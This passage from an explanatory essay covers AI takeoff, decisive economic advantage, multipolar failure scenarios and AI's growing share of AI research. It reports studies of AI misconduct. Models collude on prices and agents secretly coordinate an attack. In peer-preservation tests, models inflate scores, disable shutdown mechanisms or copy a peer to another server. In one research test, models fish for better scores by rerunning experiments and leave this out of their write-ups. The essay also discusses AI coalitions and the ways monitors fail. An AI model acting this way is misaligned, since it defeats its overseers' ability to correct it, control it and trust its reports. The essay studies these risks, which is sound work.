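Sytsma gives examples of both outcomes. In his "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The two sides are then 0.81 and 0.04, and the lead grows. In his "scaling wall", where AI progress stalls, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λx and λz are both −0.25. The two sides are then 0.005 and 0.0625, and the lead disappears.

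These gaps are logarithms, so the income ratio itself grows faster than they do. In the flywheel example, with plentiful hardware, the logarithm of the ratio soon doubles about once a year, which means the ratio is squared about once a year. A leader that was twice as rich would be four times as rich a year later, then 16 times, then 256 times. Ord describes such growth as faster than exponential, though it never reaches infinity in a finite time. The acceleration that Davidson assumed in his curve therefore also appears here, in the growing gap between two economies.

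Hardware usually runs short before the ratio gets that far. The loop that matters then runs from income to hardware, from hardware to technology, and back to income. If investors respond quickly, the lead grows when

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

A third example, the "stable gap", shows the effect of scarce hardware. Its β·ρ of 0.08 exceeds its λx·λz of 0.0225, so the leader would pull away if hardware were plentiful. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the comparison are 0.010 and 0.015, and the gap slowly closes. In the flywheel example they are 0.09 and 0.02, so the gap still widens, but its logarithm takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. Scarce hardware therefore slows the leader, but the follower still falls further behind if the leader can turn its extra income into hardware fast enough.

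### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters. Sytsma based some ranges on past experience, such as how quickly people adopted smartphones and how long companies take to build chip factories. He found no precedent for β and ρ, so he used the full range from 0 to 1. He then ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from its range, with every value equally likely. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment, and each lasted 20 simulated years.

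| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but by less than 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

In the last column, the results for 6 and 12 months fall between 45 and 57 percent. A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap closes, but it makes the widening gaps more extreme because the leader starts out much richer. With average values of φ and ξ and fast investment, a 24-month head start makes the leader more than seven times as rich as the follower before any feedback begins, compared with only about 28 percent richer for a three-month head start.

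With a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output. To open that gap from equality in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which full automation raises growth from about 2 percent a year to 18 percent. If the leader grew at 18 percent for 20 years and the follower stayed at 2 percent, the leader would end up 18 times as rich as the follower.

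In the middle group of runs, where the gap was widening but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. The definition counts these runs as decisive economic advantages, but most people would not, and 20 years leaves plenty of time for conditions to change.

A 100-fold gap emerged in 2,024 runs. Technology was self-reinforcing (λx was positive) in 1,942 of them, or 96 percent. Of the other 82, 80 reached that gap through the hardware loop and two through the flywheel alone. In a short summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

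A flywheel hardly ever produces a 100-fold gap by itself because the leader runs short of hardware first. He attributes the rarity of pure flywheels to the narrow conditions they require, but the inequality β·ρ > λx·λz is easy to satisfy. If each parameter is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, about 86 percent of the draws with a negative λx satisfy it.

### How much do the percentages mean?

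The percentages are shares of the parameter values that Sytsma chose to try, not probabilities, and he says the results are not forecasts. The range for λx matters most. Because it runs from −0.30 to 0.50, about 62 percent of the draws have a positive value, which means that a technological lead reinforces itself. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78 percent reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs in which technology spread to the follower. For someone who is sure that λx is negative, the relevant figure is therefore about 5 percent, not the 39 to 62 percent in the table.

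The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a short calculation. Sytsma takes software progress of about 1.4 per year in logarithms and assumes that automated research quadruples this rate for the leader alone, which adds 4.2. He then assumes that half of this extra progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the benefit is unavailable to the follower, which gives about 0.53. Studies of past AI progress give some support for the half, but the quarter is a guess about the very question that Davidson could not settle. If only a tenth were unavailable to the follower, the limit would be 0.21, and about 41 percent of the draws would have a positive λx. The calculation also estimates a fixed gain per year, whereas the model multiplies λx by the gap, so the leader's yearly gain keeps rising as it pulls ahead.

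Sytsma acknowledges that if followers found it easier to catch up from further behind, some leads that grow without limit in the model would instead settle at a very large but finite gap. The model also has only two blocs, so it cannot account for Davidson's first objection, that several followers could pool their resources.

The simulations do support the more modest conclusion that a lead can grow without recursive self-improvement, even when knowledge spreads, as long as the leader learns enough from using AI and reinvests enough of the proceeds. This matters because people who expect power to stay spread out often assume that the diffusion of knowledge is enough to keep it that way.

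### Could the follower break the loop?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts when the leader is already five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. Its medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages, and lowers λx by 0.04. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. He applied both to the runs that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap and counted how many no longer reached it by year 20.

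| Policy | Strength | Avoided without self-reinforcing technology | Avoided with self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 30% | 3% |
| Denial | Medium | 68% | 6% |
| Denial | Strong | 93% | 12% |
| Containment | Weak | 10% | 0.3% |
| Containment | Medium | 15% | 0.6% |
| Containment | Strong | 19% | 0.8% |

The contrast between the last two columns follows from the equations. In Sytsma's example of an intelligence explosion, medium denial lowers λx from 0.10 to 0.06, so the technology gap still reinforces its own growth. The hardware loop is easier to weaken because the policy acts on several parts of it at once. In the flywheel example with scarce hardware, medium denial changes the two sides of the inequality from 0.09 and 0.02 to 0.058 and 0.034. The gap still widens, but its logarithm takes more than 12 years to double instead of four and a half. Some of the successes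 in the table may also be long delays, since the count stops at year 20.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial works in about a quarter of cases if the follower starts early and in far fewer if it waits. It fits the other runs less well, because in those runs strengthening denial at the same fivefold gap raises its success rate from 30 to 93 percent, and strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points.

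The follower must also be able to carry out the policy. A country with a fifth of the leader's income can restrict the leader's access to chips only if it, or a friendly country, controls something the leader cannot replace, such as ASML's machines. With American controls on AI chips, the country that is ahead is instead restricting the one behind.

### What if people remain necessary?

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labor. If one country has AI that does the work of 99 people for every human worker and another has AI that does the work of nine, their effective labor forces are 100 and 10 per person, a ratio of 10. An appendix to the report relaxes the assumption with a standard formula:

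L = (1 + A^ε)^(1/ε)

Here A is the work done by AI for each human worker, and ε measures how easily AI can replace people, with 1 meaning full replacement. If ε is 0.5, the ratio between the two countries falls from 10 to about 7.5, which is still a large advantage. According to the appendix, a decisive economic advantage remains possible. That seems right for values of ε between 0 and 1, the range the appendix covers.

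But if AI and people need each other, so that neither can do much alone, ε in the formula is negative. If ε is −1, the two countries' effective labor forces are 0.99 and 0.90. The country with eleven times as much AI has only 10 percent more effective labor, because its human workers are the bottleneck.

Many economists expect something like this to last a long time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth speeds up greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Software makes up about 2 percent of output, so even an unlimited supply would make a country only about 2 percent richer if everything else stayed the same.

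Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model on this idea and fitted it to American data. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so automation helps mainly by moving work from people to faster-improving machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that the model forecasts output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks the weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do.

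These forecasts limit how far Sytsma's model applies to a gradual takeoff, though they don't contradict it, because the model begins only when AI can do all the work. While some tasks still need people, a country with far more AI than its rival may be only slightly richer, and so have little extra income to spend on hardware. The loops could then start late and all at once, when AI takes over the last important tasks that still need people, and a country that had seemed only slightly ahead could quickly extend its lead.

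## The view that humans can lose even if no single actor wins

People could lose control of the future even if nobody gains a decisive advantage through technology or growth and several AI powers keep one another in check. A balance of power protects people only if they control at least some of the powers in it.

Kokotajlo later stopped treating decisive advantage as the main event to watch for. In *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over* (2020), he proposed watching instead for a "point of no return", after which people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. That point could come years before any AI could take over. It could also come without any single actor winning, if competition pushed people out of the institutions they rely on, many AI systems failed together, or AIs with rival owners joined forces against those owners.

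### Production that nobody controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes a competitive scenario he calls the "production web". Several technology companies sell software that does a manager's job. It first recommends decisions and later manages staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robot-built goods. Eventually they need nothing from companies outside the web. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers.

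Each company roughly maximizes production in its own industry, but its real objective lies in a huge network of parameters that its developers tuned on early business results. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies harm consumers. The companies also switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with no useful records. By the time everybody agrees that the companies are not working for humanity, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

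Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Critch calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step, just as a group walking to a restaurant keeps going if one person wanders off. Fixing or shutting down one company might therefore achieve little. He recommends building AIs that strongly prefer not to marginalize humans and reducing the competitive pressure.

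The pressure can work even if automated companies start small. Suppose companies that keep people in charge produce 90 percent of output and grow 5 percent a year, while fully automated ones produce the other 10 percent and grow 15 percent. The automated companies overtake the others after about 24 years. If both groups grow ten times as fast, they do so after just over four years.

The step from automated companies to companies that kill their owners is doubtful. Christiano replied to Critch that a company with aligned AI would also be fully automated, trade in the same web of companies and produce about as efficiently as any other. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Competition may force it to produce as cheaply as possible, but its owners can still decide what to do with the profits.

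Pollution provides a partial answer. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn its shareholders $1 million from an activity that costs the shareholders of every company, its own included, $10,000. Each company's decision to go ahead gains its own shareholders $990,000, but if all the companies go ahead, each group of shareholders loses $9 million overall. The loss of water and oxygen in Critch's story could happen this way even if every company served its owners. But governments already limit ordinary pollution, and aligned AI could help the owners negotiate and enforce a limit. So the story depends on either companies that don't serve their owners or governments too weak to restrain companies that do.

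### Can people copy whatever works?

Christiano had stated his objection more generally in 2019 as the "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence. He meant flexible influence, which people can later use for whatever they turn out to want, so they would not have to decide what a good future looks like before competing.

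If people with aligned AI start with 99 percent of the world's resources, they can save, invest and build the same factories as the unaligned systems, and they should still have about 99 percent at the end. This assumes that keeping AI aligned slows growth only a little. Suppose unaligned systems double their resources every year, while alignment precautions reduce people's growth to 90 percent a year. The unaligned systems catch up after about 90 years, which leaves people a lot of time to respond. If the precautions reduce people's growth to 50 percent a year, the unaligned systems catch up after about 16 years.

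Christiano himself discussed many ways the assumption could fail. One is that it may be easier to build AIs and institutions that pursue goals people can easily check, such as profit, than ones that pursue what people would want on reflection. Another is that people need food and air. An AI that needs neither can threaten to release a pandemic, and people gain nothing by releasing one in return.

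Other threats are also hard to copy. Suppose an unaligned AI threatens a war that people would have a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of everything being destroyed. People value winning at 3, living on the AI's terms at 2, and destruction at 0. Fighting is worth 1.8 to them on average, so they give in. If the AI places no value on a world it doesn't control, it loses nothing by going to war. People with the same weapons could make the same threat, but the AI would have no reason to believe that they preferred destruction to compromise.

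The assumption is also about groups with similar resources, so it is little reassurance to people who have none. Shareholders can own part of an automated company, but people who live on wages have nothing to invest once those wages disappear, even if every company remains perfectly loyal to its owners.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from this dependence on work. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy something. They also influence them without trying, because companies, governments and cultures need human labor and thought. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen the world without it. AI could remove it and then weaken deliberate influence too.

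In the United States, about 60 percent of output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Companies produce what people want largely because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If AI does the work instead, companies will increasingly produce for whoever receives the income, which could be a small number of owners or other automated companies.

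Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order or that the army will let someone else take over. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to behave similarly. It could depend on its citizens even less, because AI might also replace the police and soldiers.

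They make a related argument about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose influence as their communities failed. If AIs can also spread such an ideology, it can survive without a healthy human community.

One institution might correct another, but the correction could create a new problem. If the government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains more control over what they read and hear.

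This can happen even if every AI obeys people and none plans a takeover. People might stay rich while losing their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". In the absolute version, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because automated businesses would outbid them.

The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stops while some essential tasks still need people, those people keep their bargaining power. The weak links that lead Jones and other economists to expect slow growth would also protect at least the workers who do these tasks, until AI took over the last of those tasks.

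### Would politics correct it?

People still have votes, property and control of the armed forces, and they could use these before AI makes people unnecessary. A government could give every citizen shares in the automated economy, for example, or require human officials to approve the use of force. Shares are better than a yearly payment because a government would have to break property law to take them away, although a government sufficiently independent of its citizens could do that too.

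The history of oil states partly supports this reply. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. But it still needed Norwegian workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it didn't face the full problem.

Voters may see little reason to act while AI is making them richer, and the companies that benefit will have more and more money for lobbying. By the time living standards fall, Kokotajlo's point of no return may have passed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, so that people notice the change while they can still reverse it.

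A country that acts in time still has to compete with countries that don't. Guive Assadi makes the general argument in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, where he defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of agriculture is a past example. Early farmers often ate worse than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming groups grew and displaced the others. No group could have prevented this by declining to farm.

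Assadi considers three ways to avoid such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, and a strong advantage for defense. A world government could forbid a damaging kind of competition everywhere, and a treaty could do the same if states could detect and punish cheating. If defense had a strong advantage, a society that chose a slower, more human way of life would fall behind economically, but its neighbors could not conquer it.

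Assadi's argument makes a multipolar outcome look less safe than the view that power will stay spread out suggests. A world government that could stop all harmful competition would be a singleton, which supporters of a balance of power want to avoid. Strong defenses would let societies go their own way without a world government, but would protect them from invasion, not from their own companies and officials. His worry applies in full only if competition is intense. A society that sacrifices 1 percent of its output to keep people in charge may survive for a very long time, but one that sacrifices 90 percent probably won't.

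### Many systems failing together

The second of two scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a faster way for humans to lose. Developers train AI by trying out huge numbers of possible systems and keeping the ones that perform well. Some of those systems seek influence for its own sake, and they perform well because good behavior is the best way to gain influence while people are watching. Developers look for signs of bad behavior and correct them, but this also favors systems that are better at hiding it.

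Companies and governments come to rely on these systems. Some alarming failures occur, and people fix the ones they can see. Eventually society could no longer recover if a large part of its automation stopped working properly. The systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they could keep whatever they seized.

A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then makes a few systems stop doing their jobs. This disrupts other systems and makes cooperation less rewarding for them too, so more of them defect. They don't need to plan or communicate, because each responds to the same change in its situation. Together they leave people unable to regain control.

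Such cascades can depend on small details. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described 100 people deciding whether to riot. One will riot alone, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, only the first person riots. Similarly, the same shock could cause one small fault in one group of AI systems and a general collapse in another, almost identical group. Testing each system alone might not reveal which group would collapse.

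The main reply is again that separately developed systems are less likely to fail together. Suppose ten developers' systems are equally important, each has a 20 percent chance of failing in a crisis, and society could survive the failure of any six. If the failures are independent, seven or more systems fail in fewer than one crisis in a thousand. If all ten share the flaw that causes failure, all ten fail in one crisis in five.

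Even a modest chance of a shared flaw removes most of this protection. If there is a 10 percent chance that all ten systems have the same fatal flaw, the risk of collapse is at least 10 percent, however different they are in other respects. Developers use similar methods and data, which makes such a flaw more likely. Customers may also prefer one model, so that a market with ten developers still relies mostly on one of them.

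Relying on one model also makes failures harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when several agents share a model, they can all make the same mistake with high confidence. To their supervisor, this looks like a group of checkers agreeing.

The other reply is that society can keep the ability to recover. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers at once, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians repaired many of them by hand. The scenario assumes that people have lost this ability and that the AI systems resist repair. Backups and trained staff would help with the first problem, but competition gives companies a reason to stop paying for them.

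### AIs that side with one another

Christiano's systems fail together without any agreement, but AIs could also cooperate deliberately against their owners. Suppose five states share the world's military power equally, and AI runs 80 percent of each state's forces. No state can defeat the other four. If the five AIs act together, they control 80 percent of the world's military power, leaving the five governments with 20 percent. The AIs then have a decisive strategic advantage as a coalition, though none has one alone.

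To form such a coalition, the AIs would need goals that their owners don't share. They would have to find out that the others were willing, communicate without humans understanding them, agree on how to divide what they gained, and trust one another to keep the agreement. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor that is supposed to enforce a peace treaty but serves the AIs' goals rather than either country's. In one of Critch's stories, three automated organizations make a similar bargain, dividing the earth into three sectors to avoid war.

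Like human conspirators, AIs with different goals would worry that their partners might exclude them later. They might solve this by building a common successor, as in *AI 2027*, if each could check what the successor would do. Building and checking such a successor seems much harder than agreeing to cooperate for a week.

Experiments have tested some of the earlier steps. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek run four competing companies for 200 rounds. Each model was told to maximize its company's long-run profit. The models could see past prices but could not communicate. At the competitive price of 1.33, each company earned a profit of 0.08. If all four charged 2.05, each earned 0.20. If one company cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it would earn 0.34 and the others would each fall back to 0.08.

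Lee measured collusion by how much of the possible gain the companies achieved:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In markets where all four companies used the same model, Claude achieved 79 percent of the gain, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT achieved none, because its prices rose too high even for a monopoly. Mixing the models made no significant difference overall across 20 runs of each combination. Only the market with one model from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

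Using different developers helped a little, but models from rival developers could still coordinate without exchanging messages. Lee used the cheapest versions, with as little reasoning as possible, and more capable models might behave differently. More importantly, these AIs were doing what their owners had asked, and all the owners could profit from high prices at their customers' expense. A coalition against the owners would require AIs to sacrifice the profits they were told to maximize, and they had no reason to do that in the experiment.

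Tests with a secret channel give more direct evidence, though it is weaker than it first appears. *Colosseum* (2026) let two agents in a cooperating group communicate privately and compared the results with runs in which all the agents used a public channel. Without instructions to collude, the pair gained some advantage for 58 percent of models (11 of 19). If the channel made no difference and gains and losses were equally likely, at least 11 of 19 models would show a gain about one time in three. When the agents were prompted to collude, the pair gained an advantage for 79 percent of models (15 of 19). Under the same assumptions, at least 15 would show a gain only about one time in a hundred.

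Training can reduce collusion. *PROVE* (2026) compares ten released models in a simulated environment, where they colluded in 14 to 85 percent of episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, which did the task best, colluded in 82 percent. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on fewer than 200 interactions in the same environment. It colluded in only 1 percent of episodes and did the task as well as before. It is unclear whether it would behave as well in a different setting where it had more to gain.

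The largest real case so far involved a single developer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organization METR in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company. Most of the activity came from one internal model, and roughly 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title.

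The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without permission, even when their developer intends to keep them apart. But most of these agents were copies of one model, and all were trying to pass the same evaluation. Rival owners' AIs would have different training and often opposing tasks, so they would have less reason to help or trust one another. The incident makes a conspiracy among one company's AIs more believable, but it provides little evidence about a coalition of AIs from different companies or states.

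### AIs that monitor one another

Rival owners could use their AIs to watch for such a coalition. Each new member adds to the risk of exposure. If every AI that learns of the plan has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the plan has a 35 percent chance of staying secret when ten AIs know about it, and about a 0.5 percent chance when 50 do. Owners could make reporting more likely by rewarding AIs that report and by occasionally inviting them to join fake conspiracies.

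The calculation is much less reassuring if the AIs are similar. Fifty copies of one model may all report or all keep quiet. Developers would need monitors that are trained differently and are willing to report something that could lead to another AI's shutdown.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether AI models would protect one another from shutdown. The researchers gave eight models the job of evaluating another AI or managing the files that contained it, when doing the job properly would shut the other AI down. Nobody told the models to protect it, but all of them sometimes did, for instance by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying it to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had worked well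 with the other AI before. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more open and refused the task as unethical.

A later experiment suggests that the models do this because they are reluctant to harm a colleague, whether human or AI, rather than out of loyalty to other AIs. *Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the basic effect in five models, though some of the rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and across four models it found no significant difference between protecting the AI and protecting the human. This reluctance is a better sign for people than loyalty to AIs alone would be, but it still makes the models poor monitors.

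A monitor also has to understand what the AI it watches is doing. Christiano argued that attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems work only if the suppressor has some knowledge advantage over them. A weaker but more trusted monitor could miss a plan that a stronger AI hid well, while a monitor as capable as the AI it watches could be taking part in the plan.

A correct warning helps only if the AI's owner can act on it. A company could switch off its AI and lose money, but a state that relied on its AI for defense would have to disarm itself, perhaps while its rivals kept theirs running. Its leaders might prefer to believe the warning was false.

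## Is AI changing the world before it improves itself?

Christiano expected AI that could raise economic growth to about 50 percent a year to arrive some years before AI that could raise it to 100 percent. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5 percent a year until the end. As of December 2026, the record favors Yudkowsky, because AI has changed the economy only a little while its share of the work of building better AI has risen very quickly.

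### The effect on the economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the data center boom has raised output. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of output. But this raised output by only about 0.3 percent, because American companies buy most of the equipment abroad. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra money goes to imports. The stock-market boom has also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. He estimates that the two booms together have raised output by about 0.6 percent, or roughly $200 billion a year.

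These figures measure the effect of building AI, and an equally expensive project that nobody used would have raised output about as much. Christiano's prediction depends more on what people produce with AI. Furman believes AI has begun to make workers more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), also finds small effects on productivity and jobs. They think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly has older causes. Adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and companies, but most companies still use AI little or not at all. They did most of this analysis by June, so it doesn't cover the models that came out in the fall.

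Programmers have adopted AI more than most people have. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for 4.5 percent of public code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Tests on ordinary office work suggest why other companies are slower. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met about two thirds of the grading criteria, so an employer using them would still need somebody to find and redo the work they did badly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

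Christiano was right that people would see powerful AI coming and invest heavily. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that American investment in AI infrastructure will average 3.6 percent of output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroads or electrification took. By Furman's figures, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers has already fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of output. Output is still growing far more slowly than the 19 percent a year that would double it in four years.

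### AI's share of AI research

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers' productivity has probably grown much less than tenfold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. People must also still check the code, and The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer spends 40 percent of the day writing code and the rest on review and other work. If writing code took no time, the engineer would get 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much done.

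A second measure covers research and development as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it in September. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company arrived at the figure:

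1. Anthropic took a sample of about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate copy of Claude, acting as a grader, rated each on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

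At the second-highest level of the scale, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise is too large to be only measurement error, but the level is doubtful. Claude graded Claude's work, and the sample came from written records, which probably miss some of the conversations in which researchers decide what to try next.

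Two data points are also a weak basis for a forecast. A straight line from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August reaches 50 percent in February 2027 and 100 percent a year later. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points passes 50 percent in October 2026 and 90 percent in February 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

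### Can AI make a discovery alone?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported a test of whether AI could do a whole research project. Owen and Bye chose a recent training method, developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen this method to invent a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

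OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent after Owen and Bye corrected for this and excluded improvements that came from breaking the spirit of the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance, although it claimed an improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

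Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on descriptions of the human method but still did not fully match it. AI therefore seems to have trouble not only coming up with ideas but also carrying them out.

The test favors humans because the researchers picked a method that had worked well enough to publish, while most attempts to invent a training method fail. A human team with the same 3,000 hours might also have fallen far short, and without that comparison 15 percent is hard to interpret. The misleading write-ups may be the more important result, because they force a person to check everything. They are also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 26 percent, which depends on one AI's assessment of another's work.

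### Is research getting faster?

The best evidence on this question comes from outside evaluators who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimate Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that they tentatively attribute 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyze the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

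Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders have to take much of the case on trust. But METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

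A doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If methods normally contribute half to two thirds of it and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally,

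speed of improvement in methods = √(labor × computing power)

so labor has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She ends up with about 10 times, which is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Other estimates differ. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a doubling would require speeding researchers up about five times. Anthropic had earlier estimated roughly 40 times, about ten times the gain it then observed. The tenfold figure is therefore a rough guess, although even a fivefold speedup would be large.

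The METR and Epoch results are compatible, because one concerns researchers using AI and the other concerns AI working without researchers. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would progress at 1.2 times its old pace, 40 percent slower than it does now. Without its people, it would probably make almost no progress. AI is accelerating its own development, but recursive self-improvement, which needs few humans, has not begun.

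A takeoff may not be far off. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that year, though Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A takeoff that began so soon would almost certainly be sudden by Christiano's test, since the world economy has never come close to doubling in four years.

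### Is output the right thing to watch?

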